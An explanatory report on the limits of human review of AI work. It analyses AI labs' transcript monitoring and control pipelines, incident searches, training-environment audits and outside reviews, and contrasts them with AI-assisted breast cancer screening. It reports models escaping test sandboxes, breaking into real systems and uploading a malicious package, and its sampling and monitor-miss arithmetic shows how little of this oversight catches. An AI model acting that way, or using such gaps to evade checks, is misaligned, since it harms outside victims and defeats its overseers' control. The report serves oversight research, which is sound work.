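These savings may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose a threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same sentences they used to report the result, so it might work less well on new ones. The method also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. The figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes and that its confidence was above the threshold for about 125 of them, so more than half would never reach a human rater.

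### From experiments to daily work

People in these experiments had better conditions than most reviewers do. They were paid to concentrate on one task and usually worked for an hour or two, or spread the work over several weeks. Few had a backlog or other duties competing for their attention. Studies this short provide little evidence of how accuracy would change after months of the same work.

Practice can also change which kind of help is useful. As Jain and colleagues' raters got better at fact-checking, the evidence that had helped them earlier stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance became harmful. An assistant that helped new recruits in a company's tests could therefore make its experienced reviewers worse, so the company would have to repeat the tests as its reviewers and the models changed.

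Bad answers were also far more common than they would be in most real work. A quarter of the model's answers were wrong in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, and one side of every debate was wrong. Suppose reviewers with the catch and false-objection rates from the seven-minute experiment checked 1,000 answers, ten of which were bad. They would spend about 117 hours and reject about four of the bad answers and 178 of the good ones. Reviewers who knew that errors were rare would probably reject fewer good answers but would also tend to miss more bad ones, as people searching for rare targets do.

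Experts could then examine the 182 rejected answers instead of all 1,000. They would find about four of the ten bad answers, compared with about two if they examined 182 answers chosen at random. At these rates, 117 hours of assisted non-expert work would only double the number of bad answers the experts found per hour.

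## How AI labs review their own models' transcripts

AI labs monitor their own agents in a similar way, except that models do the first reading instead of non-experts. The models pass a tiny fraction of what they read to a few specialists for review.

### Fifty transcripts a week

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of Claude. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the stages. Software first samples the traffic, at rates ranging from all of it for some uses to a small fraction of 1% for others. Two monitors, both versions of Claude, then look for misbehaviour. One reads only what the agent wrote, and the other also reads the instructions and material the agent received. A further filter removes false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for people to read. These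 readers are researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI safely even if it might be working against its users.

In the sabotage experiment with human auditors, each research project took 90 minutes to audit. At that pace, reading 50 transcripts a week would take 75 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Reading all of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that the monitors flag each week would take 150,000 hours, or about 3,750 full-time jobs. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents work around the clock, the researchers reading 50 transcripts a week would spend about one hour reading for every 67,000 hours of agent work.

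Only one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a researcher, so a great deal depends on how well the filter chooses. The chance that the whole process catches a serious case is a product of four numbers:

Share of serious cases caught = share sampled × share flagged × share kept by the filter × reader's catch rate

Suppose the four rates are 50%, 80%, 80% and 75% (these figures are invented). The process would then catch 24% of serious cases. Perfect readers would raise this to 32%, and sampling everything would raise it to 48%. But sampling everything would also produce about twice as many flags, so the lab would have to either double the reading hours or make the filter stricter.

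Sampling works better for habits than for single events. If software examines a share s of transcripts and a behaviour occurs in n of them, then:

Chance of examining at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a lab randomly samples 5% of its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes a given behaviour at least once is 5% if the behaviour occurs in one transcript and about 95% if it occurs in 60. A lab can therefore find a common bad behaviour by sampling a small share of transcripts, and its researchers may need only a few examples to recognize it.

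Anthropic evaluates its automated monitors, and a lab could also test its human readers by including two known bad examples in the 50 transcripts they read each week. This would take 4% of the readers' time. After a year, the lab would have about 100 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of around 80% to within about 8 percentage points.

### The search for security incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its old transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company did this because OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a sealed test environment during an evaluation. Until then, Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it used software to review a sample of the transcripts afterward.

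Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet, because the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agent found three incidents, which Anthropic announced on July 30.

In August, Anthropic was preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI models. Before the review began, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it in September, about eight months after it happened.

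A search of many transcripts can seem more complete than it is. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, according to a follow-up letter to the company published by the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The letter said Anthropic had not fully answered which periods, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, or whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents. These questions mattered because the fourth incident was in transcripts that the search had not examined.

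Anthropic then searched far more widely, including training runs and many evaluations that had nothing to do with cybersecurity:

| Stage | Transcripts | Share of the previous stage | Who or what did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses | 481 million | | Software |
| Closer review | 9.2 million | 1.9% | Claude |
| Runs belonging to the four incidents | 7 | About 1 in 1.3 million | Researchers investigated |

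The seven runs were about one in every 69 million transcripts searched. People decided what to search for and studied the incidents at the end, and Claude did the work in between. At ten minutes per transcript, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts would have taken people about 1.5 million hours, or roughly a year's work for 770 people. Ten minutes would have allowed only a quick look, because the runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of Claude's findings that people had to check.

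The wider search was about 3,400 times as large as the first and found no new incident of similar or greater severity. It was a very inefficient way to find incidents, but it gave Anthropic much better grounds for saying that there were no others. No company would pay people to read millions of harmless transcripts for that purpose, so this kind of reassurance wasn't available before automated reading made it cheap.

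The higher the search's catch rate, the more reassuring the result. The search found all four known incidents again, which makes them a small seeded test, but four successes out of four are consistent with a true catch rate as low as about 40%. The known incidents were also alike, since all came from exercises built by the same outside partner. A very different incident might have been harder to find.

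### Why a few transcripts took months

Finding an incident and understanding it took very different amounts of work. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and it seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake.

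By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw single pieces of the same evidence, without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

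Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased in a way that let it continue the task, and said its own July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. The July team had the right transcripts but not enough time to study them. Acting quickly was still reasonable, because outside organisations needed to know that someone had broken into their systems. A lab could reduce the conflict between speed and careful study by announcing the facts at once and explaining them later.

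Another investigation involved a much smaller set of runs, which came to light quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times between July 25 and 28. It reported on August 4 that some of the runs had affected real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and went beyond the exercise in nine of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined one of the nine in depth and the other eight more briefly. It came out on October 23, eleven weeks after AISI's report, although the researchers were surely doing other work too.

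For the four earlier incidents, Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks. METR can see transcripts beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with its investigators. The incidents involved seven runs in all, so an outside investigation of this length, on top of Anthropic's own, suggests how much time a thorough answer takes.

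### Conversations from contractors

Anthropic also had to check its feedback contractors' conversations, because its filters against biological misuse had been off. Claude Sonnet 5 went through every message the contractors sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web.

Sorting the flagged transcripts by source eliminated all but 62 (5%). Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, had written 757 (63%). Another 378 (32%) apparently came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the problem.

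At 20 minutes each, 1,197 transcripts would take about 400 hours to read and 62 would take about 21. Most of that reduction came from records of who was doing what and didn't require anyone to judge the biology. Developers could do the same for coding agents by recording which dangerous-looking actions are part of an authorised test.

Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic reasoned that anyone seeking serious help with a biological weapon would need to keep using the model for weeks, which should leave more than an isolated conversation. This makes the result more reassuring than the number 62 alone would be.

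Having specialists read a sample of the unflagged conversations would have been a poor check on the scan. If they had read 1,000 at random and found nothing harmful, they could have concluded only that fewer than about 0.3% were harmful, which allows for up to about 3,000 in a million. Seeding the scan with known harmful conversations would test it with far less reading.

### Decisions about training environments

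Transcripts can also reveal problems in a model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in simulated environments and receives rewards for success. A badly designed environment can reward cheating, so Anthropic uses an automated system to review its environments before and during training, and people decide what to do about the ones it flags.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use during the freeze for faults such as broken tasks and rewards a model could obtain by cheating.

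Stopping production gave the reviewers time to catch up, which hiring alone might not have done. It also shifted more of the work to the people who had built the environments, because Anthropic asked them to test and fix their own during the pause. This resembles asking programmers to check an agent's code before they submit it, but the builders had a stronger incentive because an environment that failed stayed out of training.

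Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should prevent some mistakes but will slow each decision unless the automated review also becomes more precise. Anthropic expects to work with the environments' owners on improving that precision.

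### METR's reading of the risk report

A lab's own staff may be too close to its work to judge it fairly, and they have an interest in a favorable judgment. But few outsiders have the necessary expertise, and those who do have limited time for each company. The *Risk Report* is 186 pages long. At 400 words a page, an expert would need about five hours to read it once.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

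Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the public evidence would have.

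If the risk is low mostly because the models can't do enough damage, experts have to reassess it whenever the models improve. The review came out on October 20, more than nine weeks after the *Risk Report* and three months after July 15, the date of the models it covered. A lab that releases a new model every few months could easily be using a more capable one by the time outsiders finish assessing the previous one.

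Three people wrote METR's review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and didn't examine the transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. The reviewers' agreement with the report is weaker evidence than an independent investigation would be, because it relies on Anthropic's own account. But they criticized the report harshly even though Anthropic held a veto, which makes it less likely that they agreed just to be polite.

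Other METR projects give some idea of what closer scrutiny involves:

- For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with an earlier risk report, Anthropic's staff answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review.
- One METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in February and March 2026, and the company has since fixed some of the problems this person found.
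- METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering a period of four weeks.

Better access to a lab's information can change part of a reviewer's judgment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

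Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers advance faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent other experts from adding their attention to METR's by checking the work. Further opinions would be especially useful because even METR and Anthropic researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

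Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company has also begun publishing a measure of how well people and software oversee its agents. Evaluators who stay inside a company wouldn't have to learn its systems again for each review, so they could spend more of their time judging the evidence. But they might become less independent as they get used to the company.

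### OpenAI's alarms and release reviews

On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring of its models while they run, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the system examines the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). It is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

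A lab that pays 20% more for computing gets monitoring that grows automatically with its models' activity, but the number of people who respond to alarms doesn't grow the same way. If a lab ran 30,000 agents and each set off a false alarm once every 1,000 hours, people would face 720 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 180 hours, or more than 22 eight-hour shifts. An alarm that needs a prompt human answer therefore has to be extremely precise.

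OpenAI automates some of these decisions. If monitoring shows that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. In other cases, people can order a research job to stop, and its model output ends within 35 seconds. An automatic stop makes sense when the event is easy to define and a mistaken stop does little harm. Anthropic does something similar in its internal evaluations, where a classifier now blocks escape attempts, ends the task and then alerts a person.

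OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also sets out two reviews, one before employees can use a model that has been confined to research and one before the public can. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Anthropic also reviews models before internal use, and it kept Mythos 5 from general release until the model had stronger safeguards.

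The main advantage of such reviews is that their number depends on how many models a lab develops, not on how much people use them. Suppose a lab reviews ten models a year, twice each, and assigns five experts to each review for two 40-hour weeks. The total is 8,000 hours, or about four full-time jobs. At 90 minutes per transcript, four full-time reviewers could read only about 0.1% of the transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag in a year.

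OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before a lab continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence used in industries such as aviation. Writing one takes expert time, but a good one shows reviewers which claims the conclusion depends on, so they can spend longer on those. OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult for AI.

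Reviewers can only judge the evidence available before release. Anthropic's own checks did not show that Mythos 5 would behave as badly as it did in the PyPI incident. Labs can widen the evidence by simulating how people will use a model. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI did this in June with about 1.3 million conversations, and that its predictions of how often various behaviours would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method could measure behaviours as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that rare would appear about 500 times a day in a product that handles 100 million messages daily.

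## Breast cancer screening with AI triage

Breast screening programmes usually learn which cancers they missed, because a missed cancer tends to grow until a doctor diagnoses it, whereas AI labs seldom learn what their reviewers missed. Researchers in Sweden could therefore use later diagnoses to test whether radiologists can safely read far fewer scans when software identifies the ones that need the most attention. Their randomized trial, MASAI, enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and followed each for two years.

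### Two radiologists for every scan

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). In the part of Sweden where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. They can clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

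The second reading is expensive. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that it finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reading does. They assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, so 1,000 second readings take 20 hours:

20 hours ÷ 0.44 ≈ 45 hours per additional cancer

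Many countries don't have enough breast radiologists for two of them to read every mammogram, and double reading still misses cancers. Doctors diagnose some cancers, called "interval cancers", between a clear screening and the next one. When researchers reviewed the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, about 20–30% showed highly suspicious signs.

### How the risk score divided the work

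In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. When the software failed to produce a score, the examination went to ordinary double reading.

The radiologists saw the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists were supposed to read the images before switching on the marks. They also had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

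Showing the score was a deliberate attempt to use the influence of AI on people's judgment. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers if they knew a scan came from a group where cancer was common, and to raise fewer false alarms if they knew it was rare. The scores separated these groups very well, as figures from the first 40,000 women in the AI group show:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women per cancer found |
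|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists found six cancers in the lowest-scoring examinations, which took about 600 hours to read at 50 an hour. More careful readers might have found more, because the low scores could have made the radiologists less thorough. Skipping these examinations would have removed about two thirds of the readings that remained in the AI group, but would have missed up to 2.5% of the cancers found. Jeremy Wolfe, who helped discover the rare-target effect, has argued that this kind of triage would save far more time than helping radiologists with each scan, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

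### What happened to the patients

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the results of the two-year follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

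| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, as it had in the interim results. It could not have fallen much further, because at least one radiologist still read every examination. With AI, the radiologists made 181 readings for each cancer they found, compared with 419 without it. At 50 readings an hour, that is 3.6 hours per cancer instead of 8.4, though the researchers didn't measure the time saved.

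The radiologists often overruled the software. They recalled only 39% of the women in its highest-risk category, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. This helps explain why they found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that test. The result is good evidence that interval cancers did not greatly increase when readings were cut by 44%, but much weaker evidence that AI-supported reading reduced them.

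The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs some care, because of how the researchers calculated it:

Share found at screening = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)

Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number. If every additional cancer found with AI would otherwise have appeared within two years, there would have been 76 fewer interval cancers instead of 11. Some of the difference may be due to chance, and some of the additional cancers may have been growing so slowly that double reading would have found them at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

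Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance on this point. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and the lowest-grade form of the main non-invasive type did not increase. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

It is also unclear which part of the arrangement helped, because the AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the risk scores and the marks on the images. Other studies have found smaller gains in cancer detection than MASAI's 29%. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, replacing one of two radiologists with AI in an earlier Swedish study raised detection by about 4%. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised it by 13.8%. A programme that adopts AI triage would probably see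 a smaller improvement than MASAI's.

### When the software is wrong

Laboratory studies of radiologists are much less encouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

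| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA, did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But real screening software is wrong much less often than the 30% of the time in the experiment, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but not how many cancers it causes them to miss in practice.

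In a later study, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience as they read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, the readers saw the same cases with marks from a real AI system. On 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median catch rate fell from 71% to 39%. They also moved their gaze around these images slightly less often.

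The readers did better on healthy scans that the AI had falsely marked. They correctly cleared 39% of these scans with AI, up from 21% without it. They may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain part of the fall in their catch rate.

These results suggest that a missing mark can be more dangerous than a false one. The researchers advised software makers to focus on missing fewer cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Simply adding marks would take more of readers' time, however, since the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

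Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested another real system on mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists' catch rate fell from 81% to 75%, but their false-alarm rate fell from 33% to 14%. Under signal detection theory, these figures imply that d′, the ability to tell cancers from healthy scans, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, and that c, the threshold for flagging a scan, rose from about −0.2 to 0.2. The radiologists found 23 fewer cancers, despite being better at telling the scans apart, because they had become more reluctant to flag scans.

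The software in that study was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its results made the radiologists similarly cautious about flagging cancer. A hospital that sees this pattern could try lowering the software's threshold before deciding to stop using it. Mean reading time also fell from 21 to 13 seconds, so the radiologists may have been giving some scans too little attention.

AI support can also help people search more efficiently. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This uses limited attention well when the software has marked the right place, but it would make a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

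AI can improve screening overall even if readers miss more of the cancers it overlooks. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software fails to mark ten of them. At the rates Taib and colleagues measured, readers would find about seven of those ten without AI and four with it. Finding three more of the other 90 with AI would make up for the loss. The software had missed a much larger share of cancers in Taib and colleagues' test, 14 of 40, because the researchers chose the cases to include many errors. Their findings are therefore compatible with the good results of AI-supported reading in MASAI.

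Ordinary double reading may have a similar weakness. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. In MASAI's comparison group, the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, so the two readings weren't independent. Two radiologists who couldn't see each other's assessments might have been harder for the AI group to beat.

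### Skills after the software is switched off

People who get used to AI may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using software to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at procedures done without the software, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

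Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

This was not a randomized trial, so differences in the patients or the time of year could have contributed to the fall. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) gave several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which endoscopists' skills neither improved nor declined. Loss of skill is plausible, but one study over such a short period can't establish it.

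Even if the loss is real, using the software may be worthwhile. In two randomized trials that Sánchez cites, AI raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. With a loss of 6 points in unaided procedures, a hospital's overall detection rate would still rise if it used AI in more than roughly 30–40% of its colonoscopies. This estimate is crude because it combines studies from different places. The loss would matter most if the software failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without AI.

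MASAI offers a small check on the same problem among radiologists. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they often switched between reading with AI and without it. If using AI had quickly weakened their unaided reading, the comparison group's results should have been worse, which would also have made AI look better than it was. But they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, about the same as the programme's rate before the trial. Regular practice without AI may have protected their skills. Sánchez suggests that hospitals periodically test how well staff perform unaided, which would detect a decline whatever its cause.

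### Why the trial was so informative

The Swedish researchers knew the screening programme's base rates before they started the trial. They used its usual rate of interval cancers to calculate that the main comparison needed 100,000 participants. The programme also normally found about five cancers per 1,000 women, so they could calculate that 80,000 participants would be enough to detect a fall to three per 1,000 in the AI group, which would have allowed them to stop the trial. Reviewers looking for misbehaviour by AI agents rarely know the base rate well enough to make such a calculation.

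The researchers could also check the radiologists' decisions without relying on another radiologist's opinion. Tissue tests showed which recalled women had cancer, and follow-up revealed interval cancers among women who had been cleared. Without the follow-up, the researchers would have known how many cancers screening found in each group but not how many it missed.

A computer randomly assigned women to the two groups after their scans, so the 262 cancers found in the comparison group are a fair benchmark for the 338 found in the AI group. Without that benchmark, the 338 could have reflected an unusually high rate of cancer that year rather than a benefit from the AI. The researchers also used one version of the software throughout and planned their main analyses in advance, which left less room to adjust the method until the results looked good.

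The study still had weaknesses. The radiologists knew which group they were reading for and may have worked harder on one. Most were experienced, and all worked at a single centre. Lång and colleagues also warn that people may rely on AI too much once trials have shown it to be safe.

Good evidence about rare failures was also slow to arrive. The main comparison depended on just 175 interval cancers among 106,000 women, and the final results came out almost five years after the first woman enrolled. A hospital that adopts AI today may be using different software from the version tested, and even a well-tested system can behave differently in a new setting. Researchers who ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 British sites had to reset its threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

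The MASAI researchers plan to store the trial's mammograms so they can run newer software on them and compare its scores with the known diagnoses. This could show within days whether a new version is better at ranking scans by risk. But the researchers would have to test radiologists again to find out how they respond to the new scores.

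## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Breast screening is the only one of the eight cases in which people review real work at full scale and later learn about most of what they missed. Some rows of this table combine figures from different studies of the same kind of work.

| Case | Volume | Time per judgment | Share a person sees | Catch rate | Do errors later come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
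| Vigilance experiments | About 30 signals an hour | A moment | All | 70–85% at first, about 50–75% later | Yes, experimenters know every signal |
| Permission prompts | Dozens or hundreds a day per developer | Seconds | All, unless the user approved them in advance | 13.6% | Sometimes, if the damage is visible |
| Review of agents' code | Three times as many pull requests at one company | About 8 minutes per short function | 68% at that company | 39% of silent defects | Some, when the software fails |
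| Content moderation | About 35 billion TikTok uploads a quarter | Unknown | Unknown overall; 5.9% of TikTok's EU removals | Unknown | Partly, through appeals |
| Expert grading | 1,980 comparisons per model | 109 minutes | All | Unknown; two experts agree 71% of the time | Rarely |
| Assisted non-experts | 768 questions in one experiment | 7 minutes | All | 38% of the model's wrong answers | Yes, researchers know the answers |
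| Transcripts in AI labs | About 100,000 flagged a week at Anthropic | Unknown; 90 minutes in a related experiment | About 0.05% of those flagged | Unknown | Rarely |
| Breast screening with AI | 53,043 women | About 72 seconds per reading (assumed) | All | 80.5% | Mostly, within two years |

The catch rates measure different things, but time per judgment doesn't explain the differences. Radiologists spent about a minute on each reading and found most cancers, while programmers spent eight minutes on each function and missed most silent defects. A radiologist looks for one disease in the same kind of image all day, whereas a programmer has to work out what could be wrong with each new function before testing for it.

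Radiologists can also act on a mild suspicion with fairly little disruption. In the AI group of the Swedish trial they recalled 1,110 women, of whom 338 had cancer, so about 70% of recalls were false alarms. The programme can tolerate this because further tests settle the question and only 2% of screened women need them. A developer who suspects a command usually has no such test, and refusing the command holds up the job.

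The catch rate is unknown in the three cases where reviewers rarely or only partly learn about their errors. The known rates for programmers and non-experts may be too high, because errors were far more common in those experiments than in most real work.

Control over the volume of work to be reviewed matters too. Naito argues that review load can outgrow capacity when anyone can submit work, as on a social media platform. A hospital with a fixed staff controls its caseload, so better tools may be enough for its reviewers to keep up. AI labs could also control their load by running fewer agents, though they have strong commercial reasons to run more.

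### A weekly reading budget

Suppose a lab's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a week, 100 of which are bad, and a person takes 15 minutes to read each transcript. (These figures are invented.) Reading them all would take 25,000 hours a week, the work of about 625 full-time employees.

An automated monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 90 bad transcripts and 999 harmless ones. Reading all 1,089 would take 272 hours, or about seven full-time jobs. If the lab has time for only 50 and picks them at random from the flags:

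Bad transcripts reached = 50 × 90 ÷ 1,089 ≈ 4

This is far better than reading a random 50 of the original 100,000, which would turn up one bad transcript about every 20 weeks. But 86 of the 90 bad transcripts the monitor flagged would go unread.

| Monitor's catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Hours to read them all | Bad transcripts among 50 flags read at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5,085 | 1,271 | 0.9 |
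| 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 272 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 1% | 1,098 | 275 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 590 | 147 | 7.6 |
| 83% | 0.4% | 483 | 121 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 190 | 47 | 23.7 |

When reading time is fixed, cutting false alarms helps much more than catching more bad transcripts. Raising the monitor's catch rate from 90% to 99% adds less than half a bad transcript to the 50, while halving false alarms adds 3.5. The row with an 83% catch rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate uses the error rates that Ji and colleagues quote for Claude Code's permission classifier. That monitor misses more bad transcripts than the one in the original example, but readers see twice as many bad transcripts. A lab with enough staff to read every flagged transcript should instead prioritize raising the catch rate, because its readers will see every bad transcript the monitor flags.

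Ranking the flags can help as much as reducing them. Suppose the monitor gives a high score to half of the bad transcripts it flags and a tenth of the harmless ones. The high-scoring group then contains 45 bad transcripts and about 100 harmless ones, so a reviewer who reads 50 of them will see 15 or 16 bad ones on average. With a perfect ranking, all 50 would be bad.

But nobody would read the 45 bad transcripts with low scores. The lab could reserve ten of the 50 places for low-scoring flags. Reviewers would catch two or three fewer bad transcripts a week, but over a year they would find about 25 that the ranking had underrated, which engineers could use to improve the scores. The ten bad transcripts that the monitor never flags would still go unnoticed, so the lab would also need seeded tests to measure how often the monitor misses bad transcripts.

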